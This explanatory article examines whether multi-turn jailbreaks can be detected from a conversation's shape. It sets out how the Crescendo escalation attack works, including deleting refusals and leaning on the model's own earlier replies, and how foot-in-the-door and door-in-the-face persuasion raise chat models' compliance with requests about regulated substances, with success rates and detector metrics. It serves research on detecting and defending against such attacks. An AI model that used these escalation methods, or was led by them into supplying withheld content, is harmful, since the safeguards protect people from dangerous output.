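# Can the shape of a conversation show that a language model is being manipulated?

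## What changes when pressure on a language model is spread over many turns?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on such models also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Early automated jailbreaks used a single message. Many later ones need several turns, and may contain no message that looks alarming by itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attacks meant to draw out harmful content have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

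Such conversations are hard to recognise, because lessons, interviews and honest arguments also advance by small steps.

### How a chat model uses its transcript

A turn is a user's message together with the model's reply. A chat model usually retains nothing between turns. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the full text of the conversation so far, and the model rereads it before replying. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless for this reason. OpenAI offers to store conversations on its own servers, but it still bills all the earlier text as input again with every new message.

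*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) writes the model's context at turn t as the sequence Cₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ), where each u is a message from the user and each a is an earlier answer from the model. The model draws its next answer, aₜ, from a probability distribution that depends on all of Cₜ. The same final message can therefore get different answers after different histories, an effect known as path dependence. About half of the items in Cₜ are the model's own earlier answers.

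A model's earlier answers influence its later ones more than they should. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with four models and found that errors and stylistic habits spread from one answer to the next, which they call context pollution. In one case, a user asked for code that used one statistical method and later asked for a different one. The model carried over a setting from its old answer, which caused a bug in the new code. When the old answer was removed from the transcript, the model wrote the code correctly. In their sample, 36.4% of user messages needed no conversation history.

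A model's earlier answers can mislead it, but deleting them is not a general fix because the model also needs them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that in tasks where the model operates software tools, deleting these answers reduced success to zero on every model tried, since the tools' results existed only there.

These findings concern ordinary mistakes with no attacker involved, but an attacker can use the same dependence on purpose to jailbreak a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, describes multi-turn attacks as spreading intent across a conversation and letting later prompts depend on earlier responses. Anthropic notes that the earlier answers in a transcript need not have come from the model, so a programmer building on the model can write both sides of the history.

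### Why a check on single messages misses a split request

Besides training the model to refuse, many developers add a guardrail, a separate check that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Much of the work on guardrails, and on jailbreaks generally, has dealt with single messages. As a recent example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that known jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight openly available models. Every test consisted of one prompt and one response, so the benchmark leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns.

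Tests that use single prompts may understate how often attacks succeed in conversation. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. With a prompt-level defence in place, attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points more often as an escalating conversation than as single prompts, on every model tested. Against Claude, conversational attacks succeeded more often with the defence (44.2%) than single prompts did without it (33.7%). *EvalSafetyGap* points out that studies differ in their turn limits, judges and stopping rules, so the size of the gap in one study does not carry over to another.

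Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the failure exactly. Let g be a score between 0 and 1 for the risk in a single turn, and let τ be the level at which the guardrail steps in. A conversation shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if three conditions hold together:

- the conversation as a whole violates a policy;
- the highest single-turn score in it stays below τ;
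- some other scoring function, which takes the earlier turns into account, does cross its own threshold.

If five turns score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 and the threshold τ is 0.5, the guardrail passes all five, regardless of what they amount to together. The user may have split one forbidden request into pieces that are each harmless. Or the last message may make sense only when read with the earlier ones, so that it contains nothing to score on its own. In other cases the objectionable text appears in the model's reply, which a check on user messages does not cover.

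Reading the history can make a detector more accurate. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a detector on conversations in which attackers disguised words with a code and spread their instructions over several messages. It classified a larger share of the conversations correctly when it read all the user's messages so far than when it read only the current one. Checking messages one at a time also lets false alarms accumulate. If one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, a check that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, with independent errors, will flag about 18% of ten-message conversations in which the user seeks nothing the model should refuse.

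Giving a detector more text does not always help, however. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested another type of detector on one model and found that it worked best when it scored the user's messages one at a time. They attribute this to harmless turns diluting the signal from the few that matter.

### Three patterns

Gradual escalation is a series of requests, each a small step beyond the last, that ends with one the model would refuse if asked directly. The best-known version in research is an attack called Crescendo, which starts with harmless requests and builds on what the conversation has already established.

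Foot-in-the-door is a term from psychology for getting agreement to a small request first, so that the other party is more likely to grant a larger related one. *D-Judge* (2026) says that small initial commitments reduce resistance to more significant requests.

Many-shot conditioning puts many examples of a behaviour in the context so that the model continues it. The examples may be an invented dialogue. The only firm limit on their number is the context window, the maximum amount of text that one request can hold.

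Each of these may leave a conversation-level signature, a pattern visible across several turns that no single turn shows.

### A harmless conversation that escalates

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a model why medicines have a maximum dose. The model explains, and the student asks how the liver breaks down common painkillers. The next question is why some painkillers have a narrower margin than others between a helpful dose and a harmful one. Then the student asks which patients are at risk from amounts that most adults tolerate. Finally, the student asks how much of one particular medicine is too much for a patient of that kind, and what early signs a pharmacist should look for.

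Any pharmacology course covers all of this, and each question follows from the answer before it. Still, the conversation moves in small steps from the general to the specific and from the theory of harm to a quantity. A program that measured only how specific and how sensitive the questions were would record a steady increase. The conversation could meet the second and third conditions of Mishra and colleagues' definition and fail only the first, that the whole violates a policy. The increase does not show whether it does, so someone has to decide that before applying the definition.

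Now suppose someone who plans to poison a relative sends the same five messages and gets the same answers. The two transcripts are identical, so no procedure that takes only a transcript as input can return different verdicts on them.

### What a judgement of manipulation could rest on

One possible basis is sender intent, meaning what the person or program writing the user's messages is trying to achieve. Researchers use it to assemble test data. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, include "hard negatives", conversations that resemble attacks in length, topic shifts and growing complexity but have no adversarial intent. The data that Qiu and Li used includes a similar group of conversations, which have harmful vocabulary but benign goals and are counted as benign. People who write test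 conversations know the purpose of each one, but that information isn't available to a guardrail in daily use.

One could also judge whether a model is being manipulated from the messages' subject, vocabulary, and claims about who is asking and why. Most guardrails score this content, and a single message often contains enough of it for a judgement.

The order of the turns is separate from their content. Shuffling the student's five questions would remove the escalation without changing the wording of any question. Patterns that depend on order include rising specificity, a return to a subject the model has already refused, and a small request placed just before a large one.

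Finally, the model's answer can also vary independently of the other factors. A model can give a harmful answer to a user who didn't want one, and it can resist a determined attacker. Maple and colleagues' benchmark judges systems by the safety of the response, regardless of the user's intent. Hu and colleagues note that some data sets label a conversation a jailbreak when the user attempts one, while others do so only when the model complies. A transcript also doesn't show whether the earlier turns produced the answer. Testing that requires giving the model the final request again without those turns.

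A content-based mark is a sign of manipulation that a reader can find in the transcript alone, from what the messages say and their order, without guessing what the sender wants. Whether such marks are enough depends on whether intent is part of what makes a conversation manipulation, as the student and the poisoner show. If it is, one of them may be manipulating the model while the other is not, and no content-based mark can tell them apart. If it is not, the two conversations must get the same verdict, and anyone who defends content-based marks has to say which one.

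Relying on shape is also risky in practice. Maple and colleagues observe that a developer can make a system look robust by training it to reject any prompt that has the outward features of a jailbreak, even if the prompt is benign.

### Counting a detector's errors

Claims about detectors use four measures, which can be explained with a small table of invented counts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 conversations, 100 of which are manipulative.

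| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of manipulative conversations that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that the detector flags, 45 of 900, or 5%.

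A detector's precision depends heavily on how common manipulation is. Hu and colleagues' detector had a precision of 95.9%, a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% on a benchmark in which 5,856 of 14,038 conversations were jailbreaks. If only one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%, so nearly every flagged conversation would be harmless.

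The false-positive rate depends on which benign conversations the testers choose. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts, or 1.83%. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a detector that scores whole conversations flagged 120 of 587 benign ones chosen to be difficult, or 20.4%. These rates do not show which detector is better, because one is measured per prompt and the other per conversation.

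Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. AUC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random manipulative conversation scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two manipulative conversations score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the manipulative one scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

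A high AUC can have a trivial cause, such as a difference in conversation length. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every attack had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so counting messages gives an AUC of 1.0. For their own main test, they therefore made all conversations eight turns long and paired the unsafe ones with harmless counterparts on the same topic.

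## How does gradual escalation work, and what trace does it leave?

The Crescendo attack comes from Microsoft. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tried it by hand on the chat systems of the time, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. With at most four attempts per task, they got every system to do nearly all the tasks it was trained to refuse. Those systems are now out of date, but researchers in 2026 still use Crescendo as a standard test.

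### The visible parts

The conversation opens with a harmless question on a subject connected to the eventual request. Sheta and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks and examined the conversations in which they succeeded. The attacker typically began with neutral, rather formal questions about facts, history, fiction or policy. The messages lacked the commands and odd strings of characters that make many single-message jailbreaks recognizable.

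After the opening, the user asks each time for a little more detail about something in the previous answer, so the subject narrows from a general topic to one item within it and then to that item's details. The narrowing can be quick. The 149 successful conversations that Sheta and colleagues collected averaged about three user messages and never had more than seven, which gives a detector few points for measuring a trend.

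Later requests also refer back to what the model has written, so the user can ask for more about an item in the model's list without naming it. Russinovich and colleagues measured the effect of this on Meta's Llama 2 70B, using a mild target, a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The conversation had three requests, each closer to the target than the last. The researchers estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the model would begin its answer with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually began a refusal.

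The model complied with the second request 36.2% of the time when it was sent alone, and 99.99% of the time when it followed the first request and its answer. It complied with the final request 99.9% of the time at the end of the full conversation, but only 17.3% of the time when the first request was missing. Compliance fell even further, to below 1%, when the earlier turns stayed the same but the user named the word in the final request instead of referring back to the model's answer.

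The researchers then rebuilt the model's last answer before the final request, one sentence at a time, and measured compliance after each addition. Compliance rose as the answer grew, except when they added a sentence describing the word as controversial. Compliance still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. These results come from one short conversation about a mild offence, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other cases.

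When the model refuses, the user withdraws the question, rewords it and tries again. Some chat services let users do this by editing an earlier message, and the automated version of Crescendo deletes the refused question from the conversation history, up to ten times in a run. The transcript then contains no sign of the refusal, so neither the model nor a guardrail that checks only the current transcript can detect it. The company running the service may still keep the deleted version in its logs.

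The pharmacy student's conversation has all of these parts except the retreat, and deletion removes that from the attacker's transcript as well.

### Inside the model

Russinovich and colleagues suggested that Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text it wrote itself. A year later, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and other Microsoft researchers (2025) looked for evidence inside the model. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, they examined how a model represents its own harmful answer at the end of an escalating conversation.

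A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which it revises in each layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as harmfulness from this representation.

The group studied two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary one and one with "circuit breakers". Circuit breakers are extra training that pushes the model's representations of harmful material far from their original values, so that it stops producing coherent harmful text. In earlier tests by the developers of circuit breakers, single-message attacks of kinds absent from the training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts.

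The group trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each with one prompt and one reply. The probes saw only the tokens of the reply, each represented by 4,096 numbers. On tokens held back from training, their accuracy was 0.997 for the ordinary model and 0.999 for the one with circuit breakers. These figures may be too high, because the group appears to have divided the data by token, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets. Still, the probes were clearly good at the task the group trained them for.

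The group then carried out five successful Crescendo conversations by hand, because the automated judges did not always agree with its own definition of success. Write such a conversation as p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, …, pₙ, rₙ, where each p is a prompt from the user and each r is a reply. The researchers kept the final reply rₙ fixed and varied k, the number of most recent turns that they gave the model:

- with k = 1, the model read only pₙ and rₙ;
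- with k = 2, it also read the turn before;
- with k = n, it read the whole conversation.

For each k, they measured the share of tokens in rₙ that the probe classed as harmful. The text of rₙ stayed the same, so any change in the share had to come from the text before it.

The share tended to fall as k rose in both versions of the model, usually most steeply between k = 1 and k = 2. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which the group thinks may have differed too much from the harmful training examples. When the whole conversation was included, the final reply was closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful data, even though it contained what the model was trained to withhold.

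To find out which part of the conversation was responsible, the group compared four versions of the text in front of the final reply.

| Text before the final reply | Tokens in the reply classed as harmful |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | A low share |
| The same text in one user message | Nearly the same share |
| The full conversation with the model's earlier replies masked | A higher share in some conversations, little change in others |
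| A direct request for the harmful content | A much higher share |

The second version removes the markers that show which passages the model wrote and which came from the user. Removing them barely changed the probe's outputs, and the model generally still complied. The accumulated text therefore matters more than how it is divided into turns. The result is also evidence against the idea that a model trusts a passage more because it wrote the passage itself.

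The content of the earlier replies can still matter. Masking stops the model from using those replies when it processes the final one, but leaves the user's prompts available. In some conversations, masking raised the share of harmful tokens, so the earlier replies had been making the final one look harmless. In others, the prompts alone seem to have been enough to do this.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose one possible explanation. No prompt contains anything explicitly harmful, so the model treats each one as harmless and complies. By the last turn, the transcript holds all the context that the harmful answer needs, and the model still represents that answer as harmless. They did not alter the representations to see whether the model would then refuse, so they have shown that the change in representation accompanies compliance, but not that it causes compliance.

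The evidence is also limited to five conversations, one type of attack and two versions of a single small model. All five attacks succeeded, and the comparison included no harmless conversations, so the share might fall in the same way after any long stretch of ordinary text. The group acknowledges that the probes may track some other difference between single exchanges and conversations rather than harmfulness. The study does show that a probe can be almost perfect on single exchanges and still misjudge the same kind of content at the end of a conversation.

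A follow-up, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), seems at first to contradict the Microsoft study. Husieva and Alvarez tested three models of similar size with Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks. They found that harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as the turns went on, and concluded that these attacks do not work by hiding harmfulness from the model. The signal was strongest when the model had the full conversation. It generally weakened when they removed the history or put the whole conversation into one message. Putting everything into one message had made almost no difference in the Microsoft study.

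The two studies measured different things, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied probes trained on single exchanges to the tokens of the model's answer. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their strongest results from a measure built from conversations. They subtracted the average representation at the end of harmless conversations from the average at the end of attack conversations, then scored each new conversation by how far it lay along the resulting direction. This measure could well detect a signal of harm that a probe trained on single exchanges misses.

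The signal might also grow simply because the later messages in an attack are more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez point out. One of their harmless test questions was about why Napoleon invaded Russia, and a classifier could separate that from a request for weapon plans by subject alone. Their measure also worked less well when they derived it from one type of attack and applied it to another. If each type of attack moves the representations in its own direction, a probe for escalation may need examples of each.

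### The case for repeated tries

On another view, multi-turn attacks succeed largely because they allow many attempts, and escalation matters less. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. For example, if q is 5%, the chance over ten attempts is about 40%. An attacker who can reword a refused question or restart the conversation gets repeated attempts at every stage.

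The first success rates reported for Crescendo depend heavily on how successes are counted. Against GPT-4, the automated attack succeeded in an average of 56.2% of runs across 50 tasks, but at least one run in ten succeeded for 98% of the tasks. A competing method that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt averaged 40%, but at least one run in ten succeeded for 76% of the tasks. Each Crescendo run also included rewordings after refusals, so even 56.2% is not the success rate of a single attempt.

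The same explanation could apply to other comparisons. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but it ran each prompt only once and says that chance could have affected the size of the gap. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker had up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations. Four attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second, after the attacker gave a new justification for the refused request. Counting successful conversations without checking the round would have attributed all four successes to escalation, although none required it.

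Two studies from 2026 suggest that repeated tries do not fully explain why escalation works. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) compared escalation with repeating the refused request in slightly different words, in conversations of similar length. Against GPT-4o, a direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and escalation 71%, and three other models showed the same pattern. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limited attackers to ten exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Under these limits, Crescendo's success rate changed by about five percentage points or less on each of four models, while some other methods lost as much as 36 points.

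Neither result rules out a contribution from luck. Li and colleagues repeated requests while the model's earlier refusals stayed in the transcript. Crescendo deletes refusals, and repetition might work better when they are removed. Zhang and colleagues still allowed some retries.

The size of the advantage also depends on how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues tested the same escalation method as Li and colleagues. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% according to the method's own judge, but 17.6% when three automated judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. A lenient judge may inflate escalation's success rate in particular, because an escalating conversation draws out a lot of text related to the harmful request without fulfilling it.

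### Where each explanation puts the trace

If gradual escalation works mainly through the accumulated text, the evidence should be in the transcript. Requests should become more specific, and the last one should depend on earlier answers for its meaning. Removing earlier turns should often change the final answer. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one earlier turn from a successful attack and generating a new final answer made the outcome safe for 47.1% of the turns tested. Some of those outcomes would have changed even without the removal, because a newly generated answer can differ by chance.

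Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly the same result with one long message instead of several turns, so a check that looks for escalation only between turns would miss the same text if a user sent it all at once.

An attack can succeed without a steady rise in malice. Li and colleagues also varied the order of the preparatory questions while keeping the number of turns the same. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew more malicious, 46% when they were all mild, and 48% when their order was random. On two versions of Vicuna, an older model, mild questions alone worked exactly as well as increasingly malicious ones. On Mistral, randomly ordered questions worked exactly as well. A detector that looked only for rising malice would have missed the attacks that succeeded with mild or randomly ordered questions.

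The accumulated-text account also implies that much of the evidence is in the model's answers. Sheta and colleagues' results fit this. They gave a detector only the user's messages. For successful Crescendo attacks, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, when it scored messages one at a time. When it scored them three at a time, the AUC fell to 0.31, meaning that the attacks usually looked less suspicious than ordinary conversations. The real conversations included heated and sensitive discussions, while the attackers' messages were calm and polite. The unsafe text typically appeared in the model's replies.

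If attacks succeed mainly through repeated tries, the most useful evidence is in the deleted questions and abandoned conversations. The final transcript shows only the try that happened to work, and it may look ordinary. Li and colleagues similarly argue that when an attack explores several versions of a conversation at once, each version can look ordinary, and a defender has to link them to see the search. Linking them requires records of a user's activity over time, which a check on one transcript does not have.

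Some persistent users leave their failed attempts in the conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) simulated a hostile user who kept going after the model refused. Nearly all the model's answers were safe at the start of these branching conversations, but only about 45% were safe by a depth of 11. In such cases, a detector could look for refusals followed by further requests for the same thing.

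Crescendo combines accumulated text with repeated tries. The attacker deletes each refusal and keeps only the wording that worked, so the finished conversation moves forward more smoothly than the attack did. The pharmacy student's conversation is just as smooth because the model never refused a question.

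## Does an early small agreement commit a model as it commits people?

The foot-in-the-door technique needs only two requests, so it can be much shorter than a Crescendo conversation. Psychologists had studied it in people for more than 50 years before researchers tried it on chat models. The effect in people is weaker than its fame suggests.

### The effect in people

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the first experiments in 1966. In one, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, to let a team of five or six men into their homes for two hours to list and classify their household products. The four groups of 36 women differed in what had happened a few days earlier.

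| Earlier contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| The woman answered a few questions about household soaps | 52.8% |
| She agreed to answer them, but the caller did not ask them | 33.3% |
| The caller described the organisation and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |

The counts were 19, 12, 10 and 8 women. In the two middle groups, a friendly call, or agreeing to the small request without carrying it out, added little. Most of the increase came when the women had carried out the request, though with groups this small, the differences among the lower three could be chance.

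In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large sign about careful driving in front of their homes. About 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign on the same subject. Nearly half agreed even when the small request had involved a different subject, a different kind of act and a different person. An early agreement can therefore make people more likely to accept an unrelated request.

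Later studies found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) pooled the experiments published by then and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Comparing the top and bottom groups in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment gives a correlation of about 0.32. The technique worked only for prosocial causes. The delay between the requests made no difference, but offering an incentive with the small request did.

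*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repetition of the original experiment in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either. No study has obtained an effect as large as the original.

*When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied who made the large request and when. The request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone else. People agreed more often than a control group in three of the four combinations, but less often when the same person asked again immediately. That is the usual arrangement in a chat, where one user makes the next request as soon as the last answer arrives.

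Psychologists have mainly used two ideas to explain why the technique works. According to self-perception theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. A woman who has answered a survey concludes that she is the sort of person who helps with surveys, and then acts accordingly. If so, a more demanding first request should have a stronger effect, but the 1984 analysis did not find this. The other idea is that people want their later actions to be consistent with their earlier ones, whatever they believe about themselves. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the evidence and identified six processes that can influence the outcome, including these two and reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. If several of these processes operate at once and some counteract others, that would help explain why the technique succeeds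 in one setting and backfires in another.

### The experiments on models

A group based at the Wharton business school ran the main experiments on language models. It includes Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his seven principles of persuasion. One of these, commitment, holds that people who have taken a position try to act consistently with it. The group tested this principle with the foot-in-the-door technique.

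In a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small, now outdated OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated substance. Across the seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Commitment had the strongest effect. When the model had first supplied a milder insult, it always supplied the harsher one, compared with 19% of the time when the user asked directly. Because a requested insult does little harm, this result could not show whether the technique would also work on a dangerous request.

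The group therefore designed a stricter test, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They used three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each is a smaller, cheaper member of its family. Every conversation ended with a request for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers grouped substances from official US lists by type, then chose one of each type that the models sometimes, but not always, helped with in a pilot test.

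Each principle had a treatment version that used it and a control version that did not. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions make 252 combinations, and 500 conversations for each brought the total to 126,000.

The researchers rated each answer on three levels:

- no compliance, when the model refused;
- partial compliance, when it named ingredients but left out details such as quantities or temperatures;
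- full compliance, when it gave a substantive method with such details.

The overall rates count partial as well as full compliance. They rose from 35.3% in the controls to 51.3% in the treatments.

| Principle | What the treatment used | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier related request, already answered | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% |
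| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |

Commitment raised compliance by 36 percentage points, about three times the average for the other six principles. Every principle raised compliance on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a general ranking, because the size of an effect depended heavily on the appeal's wording.

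Compliance ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven controls, though all of them used the same models and the same six substances. The choice of neutral wording therefore changed compliance by as much as 38 points, slightly more than the early agreement did.

The figures also depend on an automated judge, GPT-5 mini, which was itself one of the three models tested (Jordan, 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). Human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73 (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). That is good agreement for a three-level scale, but 70 is a small sample from 126,000.

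In Jordan's commitment test, compliance rose from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini, but by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5, where commitment ranked fifth among the seven principles. Jordan takes this as evidence that the ranking of techniques varies from model to model. Haiku's smaller increase could also be a ceiling effect. The three models averaged 47% in the control, so Haiku must have complied with about 82% of the direct requests, and the 15.9-point increase took it to about 98%.

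Newer models seem harder to persuade. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, describes the effects as markedly weaker than in 2025. But the requests changed along with the models, so comparing the two studies does not show how much resistance has grown. The models in the 2026 tests sometimes identified a persuasion tactic in their reasoning. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance dropped sharply when this happened, and that they had to make some appeals less conspicuous to prevent it. The reported increases in compliance therefore come from appeals the researchers adapted to these models, and a less subtle user might have less success.

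### What did the early answer contribute?

For unity, the published control and treatment differ in almost nothing but who is asking. Knowledge at Wharton reports that, for one substance, Haiku's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a family member instead of a stranger. The relationship must therefore account for the increase.

The commitment test is less well controlled. In the published example, the control is the request alone, while the treatment puts a whole turn before it. That turn adds text on a related subject, a complete answer to a similar question, and the model's agreement to help. Any of these could be responsible for the 36-point difference.

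It is also doubtful that the model agreed to anything. Jordan describes the first answer as scripted, meaning that the researchers supplied it. A scripted answer has the same effect on a chat model as an identical answer the model wrote itself, but a person remembers having agreed and could object if someone invented the agreement.

At least three explanations fit the result.

Meincke and colleagues think it most plausible that models learn human social patterns from their training. The text they learn from is full of people who follow through on what they have begun, and the human raters who help to train them reward cooperative answers. A model trained this way might act as if an earlier yes bound it. If so, the agreement itself should have some effect even when the next request is about something else, as it did on people in Freedman and Fraser's second experiment. The researchers gave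 Dolan one piece of indirect evidence that human patterns matter, though it concerns social proof rather than commitment. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured an action made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AI systems had no effect.

One possible explanation is that the first answer sets a precedent. The transcript now contains an example of a sensitive question answered in full, and models tend to continue patterns in their context. Many-shot conditioning uses the same tendency with far more examples. If this explanation is right, the first answer should work equally well when someone else has written it. Microsoft's finding that Crescendo generally still worked as one long user message fits this explanation better than it fits a habit of consistency.

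The early exchange fills the transcript with ordinary chemistry, and this topical context makes the next request look like part of a chemistry lesson. The earlier answer may also contain terms and steps that the model can reuse. Neither effect depends on an earlier agreement, so a page from a textbook should work the same way.

The group's test of reciprocity gives some evidence against topical context as the explanation for the commitment effect. In the published example, the user supplies instructions for an easier related substance in both the control and the treatment, but the treatment presents them as a greater favour. Both versions therefore contain related chemistry but no earlier answer from the model. Compliance was 24% and 31%, far below the 83% for commitment and below the 47% for the bare request. If related text were enough to raise compliance, both figures should have been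 high. The comparison is rough, because an unrequested favour may make a model more cautious, and the controls show that small differences in wording can matter a great deal.

### When the large request comes first

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so large that the other person refuses, then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller one. The usual explanation is that the requester has made a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

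The door-in-the-face effect has held up better in direct replications than foot-in-the-door. *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century* reports compliance rates similar to those from 1975. The average effect is still small. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and people saying yes, and no significant effect on whether they did what they had agreed to do.

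Following a refused large request with a smaller one can help test the explanations, because they predict different results. If models simply reproduce human responses to persuasion, the first refusal should make them more likely to agree to the smaller request. If they continue in line with their earlier reply, whether through a habit of consistency or through precedent, it should make them more likely to refuse again.

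Jordan tested this on nine models. Each of the 60 small requests asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. The large version asked the model to rank every member of the class, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject. Each model received each small request ten times per condition, and an answer counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as such. The figures are percentages of small requests answered.

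| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
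| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The last column includes some conversations in which the model had answered part of the large request. Leaving these out changes some figures but not the general result. Four Claude models became more willing after the large request, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less willing. The differences for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to rule out chance.

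The three models in the Wharton study also responded differently to the two techniques. An early small agreement raised compliance on all three, but starting with a larger request that the model refused lowered compliance on Haiku and had no clear effect on the other two. In people, both techniques have small positive effects of about the same size, so no general rule about human-like behaviour predicts this split.

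The harmless question put text on the same subject into the transcript and was also a small request that the model granted, yet it lowered every model's compliance, by 17.8 points on average. This counts against explaining the effect of the early agreement by topical context, or by a habit of consistency so broad that an ordinary helpful answer would trigger it. The result is consistent with precedent as an explanation, because a factual answer about what airlines do is not an example of criticising an airline.

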